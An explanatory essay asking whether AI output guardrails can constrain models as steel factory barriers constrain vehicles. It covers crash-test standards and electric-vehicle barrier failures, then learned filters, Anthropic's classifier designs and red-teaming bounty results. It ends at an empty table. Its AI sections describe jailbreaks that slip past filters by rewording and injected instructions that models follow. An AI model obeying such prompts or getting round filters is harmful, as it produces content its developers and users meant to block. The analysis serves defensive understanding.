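# Can output guardrails around AI models constrain them the way steel barriers constrain factory vehicles?

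## What makes a factory guardrail independent of the driver?

A guardrail in a factory or warehouse is a low steel barrier that keeps forklifts and other industrial vehicles away from people, machines and walls. Software developers use the same word for programs and rules that limit the output of AI models. A steel rail stops a truck whether or not the driver wants to stop, and people who buy or regulate AI systems would like a similar limit. Most AI guardrails, however, are themselves trained models, and they can block a dangerous output only if they classify it as dangerous. How closely such software can match a steel rail's independence depends on what makes the rail independent of the driver.

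### The rail and the truck

The barrier has one or more horizontal rails on upright posts, which heavy anchors hold to the concrete floor. *New Standard for Crash Testing Industrial Guardrails and Barriers*, from the American manufacturers' association ProGMA, lists what these barriers protect: pedestrian walkways, storage racks, automated machinery, building columns and electrical equipment. ANSI's *Test Method for Crash Testing Industrial Guardrail Barriers and Barrier Posts* (2021) notes that installers leave some distance between the barrier and whatever it protects. They need that distance because a steel rail works by bending. When a truck hits it, the rail bends a little and stays bent, pushing back on the truck and passing the load through the posts and anchors into the floor.

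The steel responds to the truck's weight and speed, the angle of impact and the height at which the truck makes contact, not to the driver's intention. A driver who has fainted, one who has misjudged a turn and one who is aiming at the rail all meet the same resistance if those quantities are the same. Intention does matter earlier, when the driver chooses a speed and a route. An angry driver can go faster than the manufacturer's rating allows for, or steer round the end of the rail. But those are problems of strength and layout, and they don't give the driver control over how the steel behaves when the truck reaches it.

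### Inherent, passive, active and procedural safeguards

Engineers who work on preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical plants have a standard vocabulary for this kind of difference. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, sorts safeguards into four categories and illustrates all of them with the job of cutting grass:

- An inherent safeguard removes the hazard or shrinks it to a tolerable size. A string trimmer has no sharp spinning blade.
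- A passive safeguard leaves the hazard in place and contains it by construction. The metal deck of a rotary mower keeps hands and feet away from the blade.
- An active safeguard detects an unsafe condition and then does something about it. A "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.
- A procedural safeguard depends on people following instructions. An employer can train the operator to wear steel-toed shoes.

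Hendershot, a chemical engineer, ranks safeguards from most to least reliable and robust as inherent, passive, active and procedural, though he cautions that this order usually holds, but not always. In a warehouse, a separate building for pedestrians would be an inherent safeguard. The steel rail is passive rather than inherent, because a heavy truck is still moving on the other side of it. A sensor that slows trucks near a crossing is active, and driver training is procedural.

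The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, defines passive devices in a one-page notice for plant workers, *What passive safety equipment do you have in your plant?* (2010). These devices have no sensors or moving parts, and they do not have to detect an unsafe condition or take any action. They protect through their construction, such as the thickness of a layer of fireproofing or the height of the wall around a storage tank. CCPS also warns that such equipment decays. Fireproofing falls off, containment walls develop holes, and workers who pass the equipment every day rarely notice its condition.

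Other authorities define passive protection differently. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) defines a passive measure as one that works without human, mechanical or other energy input, as a blast wall or an earth bank does. EPA's guidance on that rule, *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?*, therefore excludes sprinklers, scrubbers and valves. But some relief valves need no signal or outside power, because the pressure in the vessel pushes them open against a spring, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts these as passive. Hendershot, in the chemical engineers' magazine CEP (2012), described the categories as regions of a spectrum without clear boundaries, and thought that the label hardly matters if the design is appropriate. A steel guardrail is passive under all of these definitions.

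### A scale from passive to active

The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of a passive component is the most useful for comparing a steel rail with other devices, because it allows for degrees of passivity. According to the agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a safety component works by changing from its normal state to its protecting state. This requires a signal or a change in conditions to start the action, a force to carry it out, and a means of continuing afterwards. A component is passive if it contains all three and active if any of them has to come from outside. The agency divides passive components into four categories.

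| Category | What the safeguard involves | Example in a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| A | No outside signal or power, no moving parts, no moving fluid | Metal cladding around the fuel; a hardened building |
| B | As A, but with a fluid that moves because of heat and pressure alone | Cooling by the natural circulation of air or water |
| C | As B, but with moving mechanical parts that the process itself pushes | Check valves; spring-loaded relief valves |
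| D | An outside signal starts the action, which then runs passively on stored energy | Control rods that drop by gravity once fail-safe logic releases them |

Beyond category D come the active systems, up to those that take their signal, their power and everything else from outside.

A steel guardrail belongs in category A, along with the hardened building. The agency does not require structures to have two states, and a rail is a structure with no standby mode. It bends under load, but this does not count as the motion of a working part, because the rail is a fixed object that only changes shape.

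Two common factory devices are much less independent. A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a machine. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the American workplace-safety agency, explains that when a hand breaks the light field, the control circuit brakes the machine. The designer has to know the machine's stopping time and the speed of a hand to place the curtain far enough out that the machine stops before the hand arrives. An interlock shuts off the machine's power when a guard is opened or removed, and the machine cannot run until the guard is back, according to the *Machine Safeguarding Guideline* (2021) from SLAC, an American physics laboratory. The guideline recommends fixed guards over every other type.

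The IAEA wrote its scale for reactors and did not place factory devices on it, but its criteria make their placement fairly clear. Both devices need a signal to start the protective action, so neither can rank above category D. They reach D only if the stop runs on stored energy, for example a brake that a spring closes when the power fails. A curtain that depends on mains power to stop the machine is active. An interlocked gate is only partly passive, because its closed panel works like a wall but needs an active switch to detect when it opens.

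A safeguard can rank high on this scale and still be a poor one. The IAEA's drafters first tried "no moving parts" as the test for passivity, with a list of exceptions, but some members did not want to include check valves because they doubted their reliability. The group decided to classify devices by how they work and to treat reliability as a separate matter. Its document adds that passivity does not guarantee that a safeguard is adequate, and that active designs can be much more precise. That precision is useful because a device that examines each case might let through the one truck that has good reason to pass, which a steel rail cannot do.

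### Three conditions

The engineering categories describe how a safeguard operates more than how it relates to what it restrains, mostly because a chemical reaction has no intentions. But drivers have intentions, and so do people who try to get forbidden material out of an AI model. We can call a barrier non-cooperative if its protection does not depend on the choices or good behaviour of what it constrains. The steel rail suggests three conditions for such a barrier.

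1. The barrier need not recognise danger.
2. Its effect does not rely on the inner workings or choices of what it constrains.
3. What it constrains cannot change the barrier's response except by exceeding its rated load.

The rail meets the condition on recognition because it resists everything that touches it, including a truck that would have stopped a centimetre later anyway. It doesn't rely on the truck's brakes or the driver's attention. Below its manufacturer's rated load, the steel is equally strong however the truck is driven.

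Factory devices that fail these conditions show what each one excludes. A light curtain doesn't have to recognize danger or tell a hand from a rag, but it does have to sense that something is there. Its greater weakness is that it relies on the machine to stop when signaled. OSHA therefore restricts it to machines that can stop in time and notes that it gives no protection against mechanical failure. A two-hand control, which runs a press only while the operator holds down two buttons, fails because the operator can respond by working around it. OSHA warns that operators can defeat some of these controls by holding one button with an arm or blocking it, which frees a hand. To do this, an operator has to understand what the device checks but doesn't need much force. Procedural safeguards depend entirely on the driver's choices.

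The IAEA lists wilful human interference among the ways passive devices fail, and a driver who climbs down with a spanner can unbolt a guardrail. So the rail meets the conditions against a truck but not against a person with tools. Anyone who calls a barrier non-cooperative therefore has to specify what it constrains and what that thing can do. A safeguard can also be non-cooperative without being passive. A sprinkler is active, because it must detect a fire and then release water, but it doesn't depend on the fire's cooperation.

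### The AI terms

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to estimate how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes by repeatedly picking a fragment at random according to those estimates and adding it to the text. It starts from a prompt, which is text that a user or another program supplies, and the text it generates is its output. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes this as the model M drawing an output y from a probability distribution M(y|x), where x is the prompt. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

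An output guardrail is any mechanism that checks or limits a model's output before it takes effect. In the same notation, it is a function G that acts on y once the model has produced it, together with a policy that assigns every possible output a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject). The simplest kind is a rule filter, which applies fixed, hand-written patterns such as a list of banned phrases. More often, the guardrail contains a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here permitted and forbidden. If the classifier is a trained model, the guardrail is called a learned filter.

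A classifier usually gives a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the text looks more like the forbidden examples from its training. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any output that scores at or above it. The filter can miss a forbidden output, or it can raise a false alarm by blocking a permitted one. Suppose 10 outputs in 1,000 are forbidden. With the threshold at 0.9, a filter might block 7 of those 10 and 2 of the 990 permitted ones, for a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. With the threshold at 0.5, it might block 9 of the 10 and 40 of the 990, which lowers the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-alarm rate to 4%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point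 to the two extremes: a guard has no misses if it blocks everything and no false alarms if it passes everything.

Some misses are accidents, but others are caused by people who want the forbidden output. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. The same method can work on a filter. Amer and colleagues remark that forbidden outputs often get through after a user has rephrased a prompt for that purpose.

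In a prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions, in place of those it was meant to follow. The attacker may type the text in directly or plant it indirectly, in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), covers both forms, according to an OECD summary. In the indirect form the user may be innocent, so a barrier cannot rely on either the user or the model to behave well.

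The stakes are higher when a model can act. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition, but uses the term for a system that uses external tools in pursuit of a goal. The model in an agent still only outputs text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as running a program, sending a message or deleting a file. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out. A guardrail can therefore intercept a tool call before the software executes it, as well as intercept text before a reader sees it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than when they run as chatbots.

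### How the word came to software

By the spring of 2023, people were using "guardrail" for software around large language models (LLMs). On 25 April, the chip company Nvidia released a free toolkit called NeMo Guardrails, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) reported. Cohen said in Nvidia's announcement, *Right on Track*, that its purpose was to keep applications "accurate, appropriate, on topic and secure", which is a wider job than stopping a collision. The research paper on the toolkit, *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), used the word both for guardrails that a developer builds into a model during training and for rails that run alongside the model and are "independent of the underlying LLM".

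The meaning has since broadened. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (June 2024) compares six guardrail packages, including Nvidia's and a trained classifier called Llama Guard. *Large Language Model Safety* (December 2024), a survey, says that guardrails usually work through system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before the user's text. Amer and colleagues count as guardrails banned phrases, classifiers, a second model that acts as judge, and monitors that inspect an agent's actions and can stop them. The Singapore document uses the word for measures in the design, testing and monitoring of agents.

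Three kinds of safeguard are sold and discussed as guardrails, but they differ on the points that matter for a steel rail. A system prompt that tells a model to avoid harmful content works only as far as the model follows it. It is a procedural safeguard, closer to a speed-limit sign than to a barrier, so it fails the condition on reliance. A learned filter that runs as a separate program does not depend on the model's obedience, so the Nvidia paper's claim of independence is partly justified in this respect. But the filter has to recognise what it blocks, and rewording a request may change the result even though nothing like a rated load has been exceeded. A monitor that refuses every request to delete a file has only to identify the request as a deletion, not determine whether it is harmful.

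## How do steel guardrails fail?

A steel guardrail works regardless of the driver's intent, but a vehicle that is too heavy, too fast or the wrong shape can break it, topple over it or slide under it. Manufacturers therefore sell each barrier with a rated envelope, the range of conditions in which it has been tested and they claim it holds. Many failures happen outside that envelope, but engineers in Nebraska and Texas have also seen road barriers fail at weights and speeds that earlier tests seemed to cover. Some barriers fail without any crash, because staff remove them or trip over them.

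### How a laboratory rates a factory rail

For a long time, buyers could not easily compare factory guardrails. American makers of steel rails tested them against a 10,000-pound load moving at 4 miles per hour, while makers of polymer barriers chose various loads. According to Paraventi's *Standard Spells Out Crash Testing Method for Protective Guarding*, no standard test conditions existed before 2021. That year, ProGMA published ANSI MH31.2, a test method it had developed with a crash-testing institute at Texas A&M University.

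The laboratory hits the barrier with a weighted cart that stands in for a forklift. As ProGMA describes the 2024 version of the standard, the cart weighs 9,000, 12,000, 15,000 or 20,000 pounds and travels at 3, 5 or 7 mph. It has a rounded nose between 6 and 42 inches above the floor. A rail between two posts takes two separate hits, one on a post and one on the middle of the rail. The standard also requires a dry, nearly level floor of unreinforced concrete with a strength between 3,000 and 5,000 pounds per square inch. The barrier manufacturer McCue adds, in *Industrial Safety Barrier Testing Standards*, that the barrier's weakest point determines its rating, and that the laboratory must install the product and run the test itself instead of watching the manufacturer do it.

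The main test result is how far the vehicle pushes into the space behind the barrier. If that distance exceeds 24 inches (61 cm), the barrier fails even if it stopped the vehicle, because a person or machine may be standing there. Buyers can also use the measured distance to work out how far to set the barrier from whatever it protects. A barrier that passes gets a code such as I9-5, which means it stopped a 9,000-pound vehicle moving at 5 mph.

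Britain has had its own code, PAS 13, since 2017. The *Code of practice for safety barriers used in traffic management*, from the British standards body BSI, covers the dimensions, positions and impact resistance of barriers. It also covers how a workplace routes its traffic, which a crash test cannot assess. According to BSI, workplace transport accidents in the UK cause about 50 deaths and more than 5,000 injuries a year.

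### The energy of an impact

A moving vehicle has kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, and the barrier has to absorb most of this energy by bending. In the older industry test, with 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) moving at 4 mph (1.79 m/s), the energy is ½ × 4,536 × 1.79², or about 7.3 kilojoules (kJ). In the hardest test in the ANSI standard, with 20,000 pounds (9,072 kg) moving at 7 mph (3.13 m/s), it is ½ × 9,072 × 3.13², or about 44 kJ. This is about six times as much, because the doubled weight doubles the energy and the higher speed roughly triples it.

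The same sum for every combination in the standard gives these energies:

| Vehicle weight | 3 mph | 5 mph | 7 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 lb | 3.7 kJ | 10.2 kJ | 20.0 kJ |
| 12,000 lb | 4.9 kJ | 13.6 kJ | 26.7 kJ |
| 15,000 lb | 6.1 kJ | 17.0 kJ | 33.3 kJ |
| 20,000 lb | 8.2 kJ | 22.7 kJ | 44.4 kJ |

Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a fairly small increase in speed can use up a rail's whole safety margin. A rail rated I9-5 has passed a test in which a truck hit it at 5 mph with about 10 kJ of energy. At 7 mph, the same truck would hit it with 20 kJ, nearly as much as a truck more than twice as heavy at 5 mph.

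The stopping distance matters too, since average force is energy divided by distance. To stop the 44 kJ vehicle within 24 inches, the barrier must exert an average force of about 73 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of seven and a half tonnes. A stiffer rail that stopped it in 12 inches would put twice that force on the posts, the anchors and the concrete. Even a strong rail can therefore fail if the floor is too weak to hold its anchors.

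A buyer also can't replace the crash test by pulling on the barrier with a known force. Some rules for fuel tanks require a barrier that resists a steady force of 12,000 pounds applied 36 inches above the ground. The standards organisation ASTM says such tests can be useful but cannot conclusively predict how a barrier will behave when a vehicle hits it.

### Electric cars and road barriers

American roads provide the clearest public evidence of what happens when vehicles change and barriers don't. Road barriers there have to pass crash tests from a national manual known as MASH. According to Iowa's transportation department, the manual aims at the "worst practical conditions", and barriers aren't designed to handle every possible crash. In the basic tests for high-speed roads, a 2,400-pound car and a 5,000-pound pickup each hit the barrier at 62 mph and an angle of 25 degrees.

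Electric vehicles typically weigh 20% to 50% more than petrol ones and have a lower centre of gravity, according to *Nebraska experts weigh highway safety and electric vehicles* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2024). The university's Midwest Roadside Safety Facility crashed electric vehicles into four barriers between September 2023 and July 2024, and *Watts the Damage*, in the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, describes all four results. A fifth test, in Texas in June 2024, followed the same pattern, according to *TTI Advances Research on EV Safety and Roadway Infrastructure* (Texas A&M Transportation Institute, 2024).

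| Test | Vehicle | Barrier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, September 2023 | Tesla Model 3 car, about 3,900 lb | Steel guardrail, 31 inches high | The car lifted the rail and passed under it |
| Nebraska, October 2023 | Rivian R1T pickup, over 7,000 lb | Steel guardrail, 31 inches high | The truck tore through and hardly slowed |
| Nebraska, March 2024 | Tesla Model 3 | Concrete barrier, 62 inches high | The barrier held; the car's rear end swung into it over 50% harder than a typical petrol car's would |
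| Texas, June 2024 | Tesla Model 3, 3,897 lb | Deeper and stronger "thrie-beam" steel rail | The rail ruptured and the car went through |
| Nebraska, July 2024 | Rivian R1T, 7,000 lb | 16 portable concrete segments, 32 inches high | The barrier held, but several segments moved more than 10 feet |

All three steel-rail tests and the July test used the manual's nominal speed and angle. Only the speed perpendicular to the barrier loads it, so at 25 degrees the relevant energy is ½m(v sin 25°)². That is about 156 kJ for the manual's 5,000-pound pickup and 218 kJ for a 7,000-pound Rivian, or 40% more. The Rivian therefore broke through because it overloaded the barrier, which surprised few people. The Transportation Pooled Fund Program's *Designing Roadside Safety Hardware for Emerging Vehicle Types*, a joint project of several states, notes that many road barriers have little or no safety margin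 beyond the test conditions because their designers optimised them for those conditions.

The Tesla is harder to explain. By the same formula its impact had about 121 kJ, between the 75 kJ of the small test car and the 156 kJ of the pickup. Bligh (2025), who manages the Texas institute's roadside safety programme, writes in *Revolution Requires Evolution* that engineers had assumed a barrier that handles the lightest and heaviest test vehicles will also handle those in between. Bligh calls this an "interpolative" assumption that nobody had demonstrated. It failed because the Tesla differs from the test vehicles in more than weight. Its battery lowers its centre of gravity and its nose slopes down, both of which help it get under a rail. It also has no engine block in front to keep the rail from cutting into the bodywork.

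The Texas researchers tried a deeper rail that reached 5 inches closer to the ground, hoping to stop the car from going underneath. The car still wedged itself under the lower edge, and the steel tore. In nearly 40 years of such work, Bligh had never seen this type of rail rupture, even though testers had driven a single-unit truck and a passenger bus into it, so the car's weight is unlikely to explain the failure.

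There were only five crashes, one for each combination of vehicle and barrier. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Vehicle Crash Testing of Perimeter Barriers*, which covers security barriers, cautions that a rating from a single specimen may not apply to other points of impact or other sites. So the tests cannot establish a failure rate. But two different steel rails failed against the same model of car at two laboratories, and it seems unlikely that both failures were flukes.

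The concrete barriers did better, but whether the July result counts as a pass depends on the criteria. The Rivian test met the manual's criteria because the barrier contained the truck and the people inside would probably have survived. But the segments weigh about 5,000 pounds each, and Cody Stolle, who led the tests, said they could have pushed a road worker off a bridge. A shift of 10 feet would also be five times the limit in a factory test.

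Replacement designs are some way off. By July 2025 only five full-scale crash tests of electric vehicles against roadside barriers were public, according to Caltrans, California's transportation department. Caltrans' *Designing Roadside Safety Hardware for Emerging Vehicle Types, TPF-5(553)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a project to adapt the standard steel rail still had only a research plan, which was awaiting approval. The joint programme runs until 2028. An unchanged guardrail's rating can go out of date as vehicles change, and this has happened before. Transport Topics' *Guardrail Crash Tests Yield Worrying Results for Heavy EVs* recounts that in the 1990s the Nebraska facility found that a guardrail design then about 50 years old could not cope with the growing number of pickups and sport utility vehicles, and redesigned it.

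### Height, and rails from elsewhere

Factory vehicles also vary in shape, so a truck may topple over a rail that is too low for it or slide under one that is too high. The ANSI test covers only some of these cases, because its cart has a blunt nose that sits at least 6 inches above the floor. If a driver carries a truck's forks lower than that, they could pass beneath a correctly rated rail.

A guardrail that passes its crash test can also fail by injuring the people it is meant to protect. A single rail about 15 inches above the floor can be enough to control vehicles, but pedestrians notice it less easily and can trip over it. Designs with two or three rails, the top one at about 40 inches, are easier to see.

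Some factory guardrails were designed for other uses. The American Rolling Mill Company, or Armco, developed its steel rail for highways in 1933, and a fencing system for cattle followed a year later. Both are still common in industrial buildings. A highway rail works as one long band, with posts in soil and an anchor at each end, and it usually needs a run of at least 62.5 feet. It is designed to turn a car back towards the road after a glancing blow, and it has room to bend. ProGMA's *Standardized Crash Testing Methodology Helps Purchasers Assess Different Industrial Guardrails And Barriers* explains that the factory test instead sends a cart into the middle of the rail at a right angle. Even if the steel is sound, a highway rail's road rating gives little idea of how a short piece would perform on a warehouse floor.

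### Damage and removal

ProGMA notes that a steel rail stays bent after a hit, whereas a polymer one springs back. Even a hit well within the steel rail's rating can therefore leave it closer to whatever it protects and less able to bend again. The hit may also loosen the anchors or crack the floor. The next truck then meets a weaker barrier than the one the laboratory tested, though the label still shows the original rating.

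People also remove barriers. There seems to be no survey of this for vehicle guardrails, but there is good evidence for the guards around machines. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average they estimated that staff had removed or bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and had done so permanently on 10%. DGUV also describes an earlier German survey of about 1,000 experts, which put the share at 37% or more of stationary industrial machines.

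In the survey, 32.1% of respondents said that staff frequently or permanently defeated fixed guards, such as fences and metal covers, which are the safeguards most like a steel rail. The figure for light barriers, two-hand controls and similar devices was 14.9%. Engineers usually rank fixed guards as more reliable than these devices, but fixed guards get in the way more, and that seems to be what matters to workers. Respondents most often named fault-finding, set-up and repair as the jobs for which people defeat safeguards, because those jobs require someone to see or reach into the machine.

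These figures are estimates from volunteers whom the insurers recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. In companies that at least sometimes tolerated the practice, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in other companies. The gap is consistent with lax management encouraging the practice, but a company with awkward machines might well have both more tolerance and more defeated safeguards.

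Even a complete, undamaged rail has gaps, because people and trucks have to get through. The floor plan determines whether a truck can reach a pedestrian through a gap, and no impact rating covers that.

### When a rail is worse than no rail

Road engineers treat a guardrail as a hazard because hitting one is still a crash. A rail that bends too far can form a pocket that snags the car and flips it. A badly designed end can pierce the passenger compartment, and an end that slopes into the ground can launch the car into the air. Engineers therefore install a rail only where hitting whatever lies behind it would be worse.

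The comparison has to include how often each crash would happen, because a rail stands closer to traffic than the hazard does, and some cars that hit it would have stopped before reaching the hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a rail ten cars would run into a ravine over twenty years, and five of those crashes would be fatal. With a rail, twenty cars might hit the steel, and one of those crashes might be fatal. If the ravine were instead a gentle slope where only one crash in a hundred was fatal, the same rail would raise the expected number of fatal crashes from 0.1 to 1.

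For this reason, road engineers rank shielding a hazard with a guardrail fourth among five treatments. On a new road, they would rather fill in a ravine or move a sign. BSI similarly recommends that workplaces first separate vehicle and pedestrian routes, with barriers where necessary.

### What the buyer knows

The buyer of a rated factory rail knows the weight and speed of the test vehicle, the kind of floor, and how far the vehicle intruded. The rating doesn't guarantee that the rail will stop every truck below that weight, and the Tesla tests are a good reason to ask about the shape of any new vehicle as well as its mass. But a site manager can inspect for most of the ways the rail could fail. They can look up the weight of the loaded trucks, check their speed, measure the height of their forks against the rail, and walk along it looking for bends, loose anchors and missing sections.

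## How does a learned output filter work, and how well does it hold under attack?

The danger of a piece of text lies in its meaning, which nobody can measure the way a warehouse manager can weigh a truck and measure its forks before it reaches the rail. The operator of a learned filter has little more than the filter's score to go by, and mostly has to learn from experiments how far to trust it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has published detailed results for its filters. In 2026 it relied on those filters to release a model that can write working cyberattacks.

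### One exchange, from prompt to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first design. Suppose a user asks Claude how to purify a legally restricted chemical. One classifier scores the whole prompt, and if the score is below a threshold, Claude begins to answer. The answer streams to the user in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word. After each token, a second classifier calculates a new score, and the software around the model stops the stream if that score is too high.

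The second score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given its first k tokens, t₁ to tₖ: p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), where y = 1 means the answer is harmful. In an invented example, the score might be 0.02 after a polite opening, 0.10 when the answer names the chemical and 0.75 when it starts to list equipment, at which point a threshold of 0.6 would stop it. One version of the filter uses the highest score so far instead of the latest one, because the software cannot reverse a decision to stop. Sharma and colleagues found that this worked better.

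Anthropic could instead hold back every answer until it was complete. The classifier would then score the full text once, but users would have to wait for harmless answers too. Streaming avoids the wait, but a user may read some harmful text before the score crosses the threshold.

When a request is flagged, the software in some newer products passes it to a less capable model, which answers instead, so a block doesn't have to end the conversation.

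### Training a filter from written rules

The classifiers learn what to block from examples, many of which Anthropic generates with other language models. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden content includes ways to acquire restricted chemicals and scale up their production.

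A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, then writes prompts in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and rewrites some as jailbreaks. The developers add attacks written by a model and ordinary harmless text from contractors.

Training adjusts a language model until its scores fit the labels on these examples. At every token, the model's score p incurs a penalty of −log p if the text is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. For a harmful text, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. Because the penalty applies at every token, the total is lowest for a classifier whose score rises as soon as the text contains evidence of harm. Another term in the formula continues to train the classifier to predict ordinary text, so that it doesn't fit the examples too closely.

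The written rules have no direct role once training ends. The finished filter consists of numerical weights, adjusted to keep penalties low on the training examples, and contains no explicit rule against, for example, purifying restricted chemicals. Because the filter is learned, developers can easily extend it by editing the constitution, generating new examples and training again. But they can't calculate from the weights how it will treat a text unlike its examples, so they have to test it.

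### The first 3,000 hours

Anthropic red-teamed a prototype, inviting 405 people to attack it and find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that an amateur would need help with many steps to make a weapon, so one leaked answer matters less than a method that works reliably.

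Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on this, and at least 3,200. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Under a stricter standard, which required similar detail, the best attempt answered six. The prototype therefore missed some harmful outputs, but no tester found a way to get past it reliably.

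In one report that at first looked like a success, the classifier had caught the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user afterward. A factory rail can fail similarly if its steel is sound but its anchors are loose.

The prototype also refused so many legitimate requests that Anthropic could not sell it. A milder version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the same model without a filter. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These are good figures, but the testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, so their results don't show how well the milder version withstands human attack.

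### A cheaper and stronger design

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers who kept attacking the older kind of filter had found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities". These were attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half of an unguarded model's detail. Four of these got answers to all eight, and testers needed 27 hours on average to find one.

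The older output classifier scored only the answer, and some answers look harmless until the reader knows what the user asked. So Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running it took about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to process every output.

To reduce computation, the developers put a classifier that needs little of it in front of a stronger one. The first classifier processes everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the second. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, so the developers can set that stage's threshold low. OpenAI also runs two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks only the topic, for instance whether a conversation concerns biology.

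In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, z = w·a + b, where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A higher z means harm is more likely. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. According to the paper, the probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one mid-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

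A probe this simple needs careful training. The developers average its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it. Some harmful conversations also open the same way as harmless ones. Ordinary training would push the scores for these shared openings towards the middle, so the developers gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

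If the probe's score is high enough, the second stage runs and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Hypothetical scores of 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier would combine to 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 66%. The classifier's negative score lowers the result but doesn't cancel the probe's positive one. Combining the two helps partly because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

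Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. Out of 10,000 requests, the probe would send about 550 to the second stage and the system would refuse 5. The paper compares four designs:

| Filter | Running cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
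| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The cost saving is certain, but the gain in strength is less so. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the oldest design's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced about four. If attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none by luck about one time in nine. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate, which luck is much less likely to explain. However, the bounty's rules and questions changed over time, so the rounds aren't strictly comparable.

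No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filter, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between the two results worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

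### Claude Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic used this design with a new model it released on 9 June 2026. A small group of vetted partners received the model as Claude Mythos 5, and the public received it with additional filters as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber activity and a trained classifier that examines what the probe flags. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, where it expected the most serious abuse.

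When the filter fires, Claude Opus 4.8 usually takes over and the software tells the user. Anthropic said at launch that over 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is roughly right but slightly overstated. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for the unfiltered new model. The switch therefore reduces the help an attacker can get but does not eliminate it.

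The system flagged 407 of 410 runs on a benchmark of browser exploits, in which a model worked on a forbidden task and nobody tried to deceive the filter. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often been working for a while by then.

Tests with deliberate attackers gave a more mixed picture:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
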